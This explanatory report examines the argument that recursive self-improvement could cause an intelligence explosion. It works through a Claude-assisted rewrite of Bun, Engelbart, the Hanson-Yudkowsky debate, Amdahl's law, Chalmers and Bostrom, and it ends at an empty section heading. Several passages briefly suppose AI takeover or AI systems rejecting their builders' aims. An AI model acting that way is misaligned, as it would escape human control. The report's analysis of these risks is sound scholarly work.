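# Recursive self-improvement and recursive task optimisation: the argument for an intelligence explosion and the main objections

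## The claim in outline and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which is then better at building AI. Humans may still do part of the work. Since the mathematician I. J. Good raised the idea in 1965, several writers have argued that this process could lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability. One version of the argument starts from how work is organised. An AI system that can run projects could also work on improving how it runs them.

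Something close to this happened in 2026, when Jarred Sumner set out to move Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs that he co-founded, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had bought Bun the previous December, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to Anthropic, the project produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of that time reading the output, looking for bugs and "prompting Claude to edit the loop to fix things". The loop was the repeated procedure by which Claude produced the code. When something went wrong, Sumner's policy was to fix the procedure and have it redo the faulty code.

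An AI system changed how it ran a software project partway through, though a person still spotted the faults and gave the prompts. Suppose the system also spots the faults, keeps the edited loop for its next project, and is asked to improve how it runs projects in general. If it does this well, the improved system can take up the same request again and perhaps do it better.

### The argument in five premises

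A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge as better or worse, such as translating one file of Bun so that it passes its tests. A process is a set of tasks that together produce an outcome, such as a research project or factory production. Task management means choosing, splitting, ordering, assigning and checking tasks, rather than carrying them out.

1. An AI system can manage tasks and carry them out.
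2. Improving its own task management is itself such a task.
3. Each improvement makes further improvement easier.
4. The gains do not run out early.
5. The same methods work on any human process.

If all five are true, a system that began by organising software projects would improve faster and faster, for a long time, at everything people do.

The practice in premises 1 and 2 has no established name, so this report calls it recursive task optimisation. It means using a system that manages tasks to improve its own task management, then using the improved system to do so again. Premise 3 is about the pace of that loop and premise 4 is about how long it lasts, and either could be true without the other. A system might find each of its first five improvements faster than the one before and then have nothing worthwhile left to change, or it might keep improving for decades at a slow, steady pace.

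Premise 5 extends the argument beyond project management to other human processes, including AI research. If the methods work there, the system can go from improving its own working habits to improving the underlying AI models, which starts to justify the word "intelligence" in "intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion would only require the methods to work on AI research, so the premise is stronger than necessary for that. The full premise matters for the further claim that the same acceleration would spread to medicine, manufacturing and other fields.

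Such a loop could improve more than task management. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the possible advances into hardware (more and better chips) and software. They count "improved research management and operations" as a software advance, along with more efficient training, better training data and entirely new approaches to AI. In their version of the mechanism, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

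### Models, weights and harnesses

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text that plausibly or usefully follows. Its weights are the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on some measure. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

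A model alone can answer a question, but it cannot run a project. For that it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to organise its work. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, list five parts:

- tools, the operations through which the system gets information and acts on the outside world;
- context, the information that the harness assembles each time it calls the model;
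- memory, which stores information for later calls;
- skills, reusable packages of instructions for particular kinds of task;
- code that coordinates all the rest.

Claude Code, which Sumner used for the Bun project, is a harness. The rewritten Bun had been running inside Claude Code for nearly a month when he published his account, so Claude had rewritten a component of its own harness.

Zhou and colleagues put the loop into a compact notation. The system at round *t* is a pair,

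*A*ₜ = (*M*ₜ, *H*ₜ),

where *M* stands for the models with their weights and *H* for the harness. One round of improvement turns *A*ₜ into *A*ₜ₊₁ in three steps. The system proposes a changed version of itself, something supplies feedback on that version, and a rule decides what to keep. The new system then does ordinary work and also proposes the next change. In the Bun project *M* stayed the same throughout. Claude made the edits to *H*, and the feedback came from Sumner's reading and from a test suite with about a million checks.

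*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the word "evaluator" for anything that turns a piece of work into a signal of its quality, such as a formal proof checker, a set of tests, another AI model or a human rater. By the survey's definition, a system improves itself when it helps to produce a version of itself or of its outputs that is better according to some evaluator. Whether a system has improved may therefore depend on which evaluator is used.

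Much of a system's task management is in the harness *H*, in the instructions and code that split up the work and check it, although the quality of its planning also depends on the weights. A system can therefore change much of how it manages tasks by editing its harness, and it can use the new version straight away. Changing the weights requires training, and a training run for the most advanced models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

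Training a model and running it both use computing power, which the field calls compute. Training compute is the amount used to set the model's weights. Each answer the trained model produces then uses more compute, which researchers call inference compute and which can simply be called running compute. The supply of running compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. If a developer finds a way to run an equally good model with half the compute, the same chips will support twice as many automated workers.

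Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also count experimental compute separately, meaning the compute researchers use to try out ideas, including trial models that are never released. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A system that edits its harness can rely mostly on running compute, but one that tries to build a better model will need all three kinds.

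### Getting better at getting better

An AI system that ports its second program faster than its first has improved at a task. It has improved its ability to improve itself only if it can also find the next improvement to itself more quickly or with fewer resources. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this requirement to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, who counted self-improvement as recursive when it expands the system's capacity to improve.

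LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion took place, contrasts recursive self-improvement with human progress. People have passed on knowledge and infrastructure for some fifty thousand years, which is a kind of self-improvement, but the forum does not count it as recursive because they did it all with the same brains. One might reply that it looks recursive enough, since writing and universities made later discoveries easier. The disagreement is about whether "the system" means the brain alone or the brain plus everything around it. For AI, the choice is between the weights alone and the weights plus the harness.

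Becoming better at self-improvement does not guarantee that a system's progress speeds up. Suppose that a system takes ten days to find a good change to its harness, and that the change makes it twice as good at finding such changes. If the next good change is three times as hard to find, it will take fifteen days, so progress slows even though the system has become better at improving itself.

Now suppose the next change is only one and a half times as hard. The search takes seven and a half days, and if the pattern continues, the one after takes a little under six. An acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues like this without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computer hardware. If better software alone produces the acceleration, while the stock of hardware stays the same, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

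Speeding up without limit is an even more extreme idea. In the last example, each round takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take no more than forty days, however many there are. If the pattern never broke, the system's ability would double infinitely many times in those forty days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and thinks it highly unlikely that the time for one round, the generation time, could shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Models of this kind may describe part of the path well and then stop fitting. Progress can speed up enormously even if there is a limit.

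Writers disagree about which of these possibilities the standard terms cover. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Someone could therefore consistently expect an intelligence explosion in the first sense and dismiss one in the second. The broader sense, a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement, is more useful for testing the five premises, because hardly anyone argues that capabilities will literally become infinite.

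"Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found some uses so broad that almost any technology would qualify, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark at Anthropic reserve the term for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. To avoid confusion, Cunningham and colleagues analysed self-sustaining acceleration instead, though they kept the older term in their title. Forethought uses the term very broadly, including for cases where humans do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The definition at the start of this section is close to Forethought's, so recursive self-improvement could be under way even if no intelligence explosion is coming.

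*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, cautions that the process need not involve one AI rewriting its own code, since a system of people, AI agents and automated tests can also improve recursively. It also cautions that a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself show that a sustained loop exists, because the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for making further ones.

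### Which objection bears on which premise

Diminishing returns are the main objection to premise 3. Every improvement uses up an idea, and people tend to find the easy ideas first. If the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas grows faster than the system's ability to find them, each round takes longer than the last, as in the fifteen-day case above. If the difficulty rises sharply only after many improvements, premise 3 holds for a while but premise 4 fails.

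Bottlenecks also count against premise 4. A bottleneck is a necessary input or task that does not improve and so limits the whole process. Apart from diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues name three "frictions" that could become bottlenecks: limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time, such as training runs. Hard-to-automate tasks are also a problem for premise 1, because a system that can do nine tenths of a project still has to wait for somebody to do the rest.

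One difficulty for Premise 2 is that a system improving its own task management has to know whether a change to itself is an improvement. Sumner had his million checks, which would work equally well for code in either language. The equivalent test for "runs projects well" is much less clear, and a system that judges its own changes may have the same faults it ought to catch.

The objection to premise 5 is that transfer may be weak. Faster work on single tasks may do little to speed up a whole process if the time goes on other steps, and methods that succeed where results are easy to check may fail where results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their models by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. In those models, narrow capabilities can help accelerate progress in AI algorithms while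 broad capabilities, and with them the economy, do not accelerate.

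## Improving the way a system manages its own tasks

Managers watch how work goes and look for better ways to organise it, and recursive task optimisation starts from the same practice. For example, an AI system might review medical research for a hospital. When a request covers 200 papers, the system divides them among several copies of a model, which read and summarise them, while another copy checks the summaries. The system could improve this process in five steps.

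1. Record how the tasks go. The harness logs which copy did each task, how long it took and whether the checker accepted the result.
2. Find waste. According to the log, two copies read the same thirty papers, and the checker sent back one summary in five because it left out the number of patients.
3. Change the method. The system now assigns each paper to a single copy and gives every reader a form with a space for the number of patients.
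4. Measure. It does half of the next review in the old way and half in the new way, then compares the time taken and the errors.
5. Keep what helps. If the new way is faster and no less accurate, the system writes it into the instructions in its harness.

A competent human manager could do all of this. The process becomes recursive only when the system applies the five steps to its own attempts at improvement. Suppose it has tested twenty changes, at a day each, and kept four, or one useful change every five days. It reviews the record and finds that eight changes, including all four useful ones, addressed problems reported by the checker, while the other twelve were its own guesses. If it stops testing guesses, and the checker's reports remain as good a guide as before, it will find a useful change every two days on average.

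The system has now improved how it improves, and it can use the record to do so again later. It is less clear how long this will keep helping, because the checker will report fewer problems as the summaries get better, and the system may have to return to guessing.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, spent much of his career on a version of this procedure that included people, which he called bootstrapping. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry*, Engelbart (1999) recalled seeing in 1951 that people could work with computers through displays. A few years later he concluded that they could use the new capability in the work of improvement itself and "improve the way we improve".

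In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) divides the work of any organisation into three activities. A is its main work, B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. In the hospital example, reviewing papers is A, the five steps are B, and applying the steps to the record of past changes is C. Engelbart accepts that the returns to B begin to fall at some point, and he proposes C as the answer. Improving C would multiply the returns to B, which would in turn multiply the returns to A, giving "a kind of compound return" on the investment.

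Suppose, for illustration, that the B activity raises an organisation's output by 10% a year. After ten years, output is 2.6 times its starting level. If a single improvement in C makes B a fifth more effective, output grows by 12% a year and reaches 3.1 times its starting level over the same period. That gain is worthwhile, but growth then stays at 12%. The growth rate would keep rising only if the organisation kept finding improvements in C.

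Engelbart's 1962 plan, written at Stanford Research Institute, tried to arrange for this. He proposed having four to six people build tools that would make them better at programming. He chose programming partly because it is easy to tell whether a program works, and partly because the researchers had to write programs themselves, so they could use each new tool to build the next. He expected any real gains to be obvious without careful measurement, and recommended more scientific methods only if no gains had appeared after a year. The plan also describes an imagined future scene in which a computer reviews the record of how someone built an argument and picks out the steps that contributed most and least, which is close to the first two steps of the hospital example.

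*An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, a guide to Engelbart's strategy, treats A and B as possibly specific to each organisation but C as much the same everywhere. Organisations can therefore share the cost of C and exchange what they learn, even when they compete. His examples were the American defence department's early spending on what became the Internet, and the quality-control standards that rival firms drew up together. This claim is weaker than premise 5, under which the same methods work on any human process. A hospital and a car factory might both learn to run better trials of new working methods but still have to find out separately which methods suit them.

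### A firm that outgrows the economy

In a series of blog posts in November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson asked how far such a loop could go, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. In it, "foom" means that an AI improves its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson began with tools in general. People use some tools to improve others, and these relations can form a cycle. Compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions a computer can run, help engineers write chip-design software. That software helps them design better chips, on which the compilers run faster. When a cycle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thought that these "storms" of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed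 the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagined UberTool, a company that has found an especially promising set of tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, since selling them would speed up its competitors too. It uses these improvements to make its own toolmakers more productive, and they build better tools, which make them more productive again. This continues until UberTool's costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what it would take to convince them, as investors, that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

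Hanson knew of no one who had come closer to trying this than Engelbart, though he acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could improve one another, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. According to Hanson, the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

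The loss of funding makes this an imperfect test, since the loop might have needed more time. But a team that had become radically productive would probably have found it easier to keep its backers. Hanson also thought that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart little. Most tools need thousands of small insights and a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who dismissed UberTool should believe in a small team of AIs that improves itself and takes over the world.

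UberTool may fail for a more ordinary business reason. A commenter on *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later LessWrong discussion, thought that firms have to divide their investment between growth and productivity, and that UberTool puts far too much into productivity and is too small to do all the research it needs. The commenter suggested that an AI might differ by growing while it becomes more productive, and by having no humans in the loop.

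### Why Yudkowsky called Engelbart "insufficiently recursive"

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but disagreed about the reason. Hanson had asked him whether he really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that we would learn little even from a much larger figure, because the question was whether the extra productivity went into tools that raised productivity again.

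He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, which produces programs that run faster. If the compiler is run on its own source code, it might become 50% faster. But it still makes the same changes to any program, including itself, so a second pass would gain nothing.

Yudkowsky thinks the tools failed to feed back into their own improvement because most of the work happens in the brain, which a better interface does not improve. Someone who switches from a typewriter to a word processor can cut and paste, but still has to think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from using a typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. Inventing better computer tools presumably depends even more on thought and even less on typing.

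A small team also depends on progress elsewhere, since it buys its chips and electricity and reads other people's research. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds just 0.5% to the total. He described a loop in which a 50% boost to productivity leads to a further 10% boost and then a further 1%. Together, these raise productivity to about 1.67 times its original level, which is useful for a company but would not let it outrun a world with a thousand times as many people.

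Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to explain how this kind of improvement differs from a runaway loop. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away unless something outside keeps feeding it. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. For a self-improving system, *k* would be something like the amount of further improvement each improvement causes. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a system cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It must invent a new one each time, so *k* would at best be an average over many different improvements.

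The two explanations of Engelbart's failure have different consequences for AI. If tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as Hanson thought, a self-improving AI would need them too. If the trouble was that Engelbart's loop left out the brain, an AI that did the thinking itself might succeed. We cannot tell from this one case which explanation is right, because Engelbart's team was both small and human.

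### From task lists to research workflows

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that, after half a century of failed attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely without human help, the idea had become known in AI research as the "bootstrap fallacy".

A LessWrong post titled *Idea* more modestly proposed self-improving task management software. It would be a simple to-do list with plugins, each adding one strategy for getting more done, such as working in thirty-minute stretches with short breaks. The software would switch the plugins on and off, compare the user's results with and without each one, and recommend the best. It would count a strategy as effective if the user completed many tasks and had few left over, none of them very old. One reader likened the result to a "computer-assisted human EURISKO fooming device", referring to an early AI program that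 could revise its own rules of thumb.

The comparison was generous because, in Engelbart's terms, the software would automate part of B, the choice among known ways of working, while people would still write the plugins. The proposal mentions improving existing plugins, but it does not have the software revise how it judges them. A user could also score well by splitting one task into five. Another commenter, who had spent about two years trying to build something similar, warned that the job might be orders of magnitude harder than the proposer expected, and that entering data takes up the user's time.

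That last problem is much smaller for an AI system, because its harness can log every step as it happens. Some recent systems also reach the C level. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a program in which both the part that does the tasks and the part that makes improvements can be edited. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments used a fixed range of tasks, a fixed rule for choosing which versions to build on and a fixed evaluation method.

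In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes recursive improvement as a process spread across the whole field of AI research, rather than one AI rewriting itself. Many specialised tools each remove some of the routine work that slows researchers down or makes an experiment too expensive to try. For each family of models, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas that training uses to adjust the weights. Theano, an early software library, automated this, which made neural networks practical for far more people. Better methods for choosing the settings of a training run often make the search ten or more times as efficient as trying every combination on a grid.

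Many of these tools are AI systems, which the research then improves. People still direct the process, and easing a shared bottleneck, such as coding or data preparation, helps many lines of research at once. Drexler adds that coordinating the tools "is itself a task". If so, AI can reduce the friction of managing tasks too, and no single tool in the loop needs to be general. He also expects similar acceleration in software development, physical systems and institutions. This brings him closer to premise 5 than Engelbart, but he presents it as a prospect and gives no measurements.

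Drexler's examples show that individual steps now require far fewer resources, but not how much faster research as a whole has become. He himself says that relaxing a single bottleneck "yields only incremental change".

### How much better management can add

A system that improves only at managing its tasks might finish its work just slightly faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 20 spent managing the tasks and 80 spent doing them. Halving the management time cuts the total to 90 hours, and halving it again cuts it to 85. Even if management took no time, the other 80 hours of work would remain, so the project could go at most 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast.

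Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, that is 1.25.

A system can't get past this limit by using its improved management to search for still better ways to manage tasks, because that search is also a project, with its own managing and doing. If management takes up a fifth of that project too, a search that used to take ten days will still take at least eight. Each round also leaves less to save. The first halving above saved ten hours and the second saved five.

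The 20% figure is only an assumption, and the limit on the speedup rises quickly as that figure increases. If management takes half of all effort, eliminating it doubles the speed, and if it takes four fifths, the work goes five times as fast. Yudkowsky retells a story about the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, in which forty-three people at Microsoft argued for over a year about a couple of hundred lines of code. Perfect management would have sped up that project greatly.

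Good managers also save work by cancelling tasks that nobody needs. If 30 of the 80 hours in the first example went into work that someone later threw away, ideal management would reduce the project to 50 hours and double its speed. The work that the project requires would still limit the speedup.

### Improving the work as well

If the system can improve how it does the tasks, no part of the project stays fixed. Suppose each round of improvement cuts the time for every task by 10%. After ten rounds, a task takes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original time, so the system works about 2.9 times as fast.

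Suppose instead that the first round cuts task time by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5%, and so on. The system never stops improving, but its speed never exceeds about 1.23 times the original.

| Rounds completed | Speed if every cut is 10% | Speed if each cut is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 8.23 | 1.23 |

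Both systems can apply their gains to the search for further gains. If the first round takes ten days and finding improvements speeds up along with everything else, the system with constant cuts finishes ten rounds in 65 days instead of 100. The system with shrinking cuts finishes them in 85 days. Applying its gains this way helps it reach its limit sooner, but the limit is still 1.23.

To get past that limit, a round would have to make later improvements larger as well as quicker to find. Each improvement in the right-hand column leads to another that is half as large, so Yudkowsky's *k*, loosely applied, is 0.5. With constant cuts, *k* is 1.

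So self-application alone does not produce runaway growth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* noted that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. The hospital system did improve how it improves when it switched from guesses to complaints, but whether that leads to anything dramatic depends on how many useful complaints are left.

A defender of the argument can accept the arithmetic but object that the 1.25 limit applies only to a project manager. A general AI system could read the papers as well as assign them, and get better at both. Yudkowsky made this exception himself, writing that it would be a different story if UberTool "was itself a mind" and could automate more and more of the intellectual labour that the outside world performs. Such a system might also answer part of Hanson's objection, since thousands of copies, all using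 and repairing their own tools, would be a large community of toolmakers. But they could hardly supply the insights that come from other people using the tools for other purposes.

The reply succeeds against the first example to the extent that the system is general. If the system can speed up 95% of the work without limit and people must do the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to twentyfold. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet".

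The reply is much weaker against the second example, which already assumed that the system could improve every part of the work. A system's generality determines how much of a project it can speed up, but the size of the next improvement also depends on what is left to find. A fully general system whose cuts halved every round would still end up only 1.23 times as fast as it began.

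## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in one paragraph of a 1965 paper. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control (quoted on the blog Planned Obsolescence).

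Premise 2, that a system can take on its own improvement as a task, is a narrower version of Good's observation about design. But Good's paragraph leaves open how much better each new machine would be. A system can keep improving itself forever and still gain little overall, like the system that never exceeded 1.23 times its original speed. Later versions of the argument are mostly attempts to establish how large the improvements would be.

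### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with a smaller gap in the argument: a machine that designs better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. But if people built it, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so any machine it designs that is better than that is also better than its designer. The same holds for the next machine, as long as greater intelligence again brings greater skill at design.

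Chalmers then separates three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

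All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect each of the last two steps to take thirty years. That would be much slower than what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress are compressed into months.

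Chalmers also distinguishes intelligence from speed. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers do, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The machines could become enormously faster this way without becoming any more intelligent.

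Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

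Others, including the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that the brain does things no ordinary computation can do. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers could use them as well. The remaining objection is that human behaviour depends on nonphysical processes nobody can reproduce, but he sees little evidence for this.

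The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar drawback, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

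One can still object that humans are already close to the maximum possible intelligence, or that we can create intelligence equal to our own but no greater. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

### Does more intelligence bring proportionately better design?

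Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations AI is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer, which is the kind of multiple Chalmers has in mind for superintelligence. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, like the shrinking cuts in the earlier table, no generation is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer. Both sequences are consistent with Good's paragraph.

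To rule out the second sequence, Chalmers needs to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The argument would still work if the thesis held for just one type of AI, and only over those 49 generations.

His evidence for the thesis is brief. He writes that a fairly small difference in design ability among humans, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is little evidence of whether returns stay high through many rounds. He also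 objects to equating intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

Thorstad adds that the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small, and that Turing's machines may have been unable to design anything. I think most readers would agree that these objections succeed against the example.

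 They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though it could still be true.

The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence rises by 10% each generation on one scale, it rises by a constant amount on a logarithmic version of that scale, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom. This restriction is hard to apply to machines a hundred times as intelligent as any person, because we have few intuitions about them.

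Chalmers therefore gives another version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires some self-amplifying ability G, such as programming, where systems with more G can create systems with still more. It also requires that some other ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises with G. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it, the result is as dramatic as the one Good described, whether or not "intelligence" refers to a single thing.

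The link between G and H serves part of the same purpose as premise 5, that the same methods work on any human process. Chalmers calls the strength of such links an open question but points out that they can be indirect. An AI that is brilliant at programming but knows no medicine might still be able to build a good medical AI. It would presumably need medical data and some way of checking the results, so the indirect link makes premise 5 more plausible but doesn't establish it.

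Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors is not in their interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI+ research, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Returns on reinvested work

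*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats an intelligence explosion as a problem of investment. An AI works on improving itself, the improvement lets it do more or better work, and it can invest that work again. The improvement might be a better algorithm, a faster computer or more computers. Yudkowsky asks whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going. He leaves aside whether governments might stop it, because otherwise people can avoid either question by switching to the other.

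He describes three possible outcomes using *k*, the reactor number from his debate with Hanson. If *k* is well below 1, the process fizzles. For many problems in computer science, equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing. Suppose the return on an AI's work is likewise the base-10 logarithm of the amount invested. A million units of work then return 6 units. If the AI reinvests those 6, its total of 1,000,006 units returns only about 6.000003.

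If *k* is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have long reinvested their discoveries and growth has been roughly exponential. AI would then raise the growth rate gradually as it got cheaper and took over more of the work. If *k* is far above 1, an AI improves itself much faster than society can react.

How quickly the returns arrive also matters. Fermi's reactor doubled its output only every two minutes because it needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late to keep going. If *k* had reached 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI gets quick returns from rewriting its software or renting more servers, while the returns from a new chip factory arrive late. An AI that could sustain its growth on the quick returns alone would grow far faster than one that had to wait for factories.

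Yudkowsky's argument for the explosive case starts with human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to become *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not seem to require exponentially more evolution. People also achieved everything since the invention of agriculture without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of both.

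In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution changes genes at random and keeps what works, so the improvements it found easily may not be the ones engineers find easily. The contrast with human history is a more persuasive reason to expect an AI's growth to be faster than ours, but it does not show how much faster, because we do not know how hard it is to improve an editable mind.

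### Bostrom's formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the effort that goes into improving AI from the difficulty of the job:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort people and machines apply, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If researchers apply 100 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 20, AI gains five units a month. Suppose AI systems join in and the effort doubles to 200. If recalcitrance has also doubled, to 40, the gain is still five units a month. If recalcitrance has stayed at 20, the gain is ten, and if it has fallen to 10, the gain is twenty.

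Hardly anyone doubts that capable AI would increase the effort term in the formula. People disagree about recalcitrance, which would have to stay low, or at least rise more slowly than the effort, for a long time for an explosion to happen.

Bostrom gives several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, for example, engineers could soon simplify the simulation so that it runs faster. An AI trained on a small amount of text could improve by reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such scenarios plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them. New technologies often improve quickly at first, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain simulations might soon bring diminishing returns.

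According to *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom also argues that if progress in hardware and software has doubled the intelligence of AI every 18 months, recalcitrance must have been falling as systems grew more powerful. This follows if design effort stayed constant, because each month would then have brought a larger gain for the same work. But the effort on computer chips, at least, grew enormously over the period, so under the formula, some of the progress would be due to added effort. Thorstad also denies that intelligence doubled at anything like this rate.

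The conclusion is very sensitive to these assumptions. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence will take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

### Chollet: a mind cannot do it alone

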